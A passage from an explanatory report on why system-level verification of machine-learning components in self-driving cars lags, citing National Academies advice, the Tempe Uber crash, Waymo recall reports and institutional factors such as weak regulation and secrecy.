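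They recommend dividing the conditions of use into scenarios, such as a right turn across a crosswalk, and setting a separate accuracy target for each. Otherwise, good results in common situations can hide bad ones in rare situations, as happened when the bright and dark taxiway images were pooled. They also recommend that a separate team collect the test data. However, many of the checks they describe for the verification phase still measure properties of individual components, such as their error rates, the accuracy of their stated uncertainty, and their ability to detect unfamiliar objects.

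Their advice on uncertainty applies more directly to the whole system. For example, they recommend that a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead slow down while it gathers more information. In Tempe, the woman was about 107 metres ahead when the radar detected her. The system first changed its label for her 0.4 seconds later. If the car had then started to brake gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 99 metres to stop, almost exactly the distance to the point of impact. She would have crossed its lane long before it got there. But a car that brakes for every doubtful object beside the road would be almost unusable and might cause rear-end collisions, so engineers have to test such a rule in traffic.

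The National Academies also warn that some assumptions cannot be checked before deployment. Engineers can estimate how well a system notices unfamiliar objects by withholding some known objects from training. But this estimate is valid only if the unfamiliar objects the system encounters after deployment resemble the withheld ones, and a pickup towed backwards at an angle might not.

### Institutional explanations for the lag

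Institutional factors, as well as technical difficulty, may explain why system-level verification receives less attention. Evidence supports some of the institutional explanations, but others are mainly opinion.

The best-documented explanation is a lack of outside pressure. In 2018, a company could test automated cars in Arizona without applying for approval or presenting a safety plan, as long as somebody could take control of the vehicle. Commercial pressure also affected Uber, which reduced the number of operators to run more cars. But this evidence concerns one company, whose practices the NTSB criticised severely, and doesn't show that other developers neglected system tests for the same reason.

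There is some evidence that secrecy also contributes to the lag. Uber's software was proprietary, and investigators learned how it worked because the company gave them its data. Public recall reports contain much less information. Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect empty in its reports on the towed pickup, the school buses and the flooded road, although it described the faulty behaviour elsewhere in them. Researchers cannot build a closed-loop model from such descriptions. This probably helps explain why so many of them study the small public ACAS Xu networks, but that link is an inference.

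The time and money needed for realistic tests are documented only in part. Ul Haq and colleagues found that even simulated drives were slow with their steering networks. Instrumented cars and aircraft may well be too expensive for most research groups, but this is an opinion without a comparison of budgets.

Another explanation is that machine learning and safety engineering are separate fields. Training usually minimises the average error, while safety engineers worry about rare and severe failures. The National Academies evidently see a divide, since they propose a research agenda to bridge the two fields, but this is an expert judgement rather than a measurement of who works with whom. The division is less clear among specialists in formal verification. Stanley Bak, for example, has worked on a program for verifying networks alone, but also on the complete ACAS Xu encounters and on camera-based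 braking, and the program NNV has taken part in both annual competitions.
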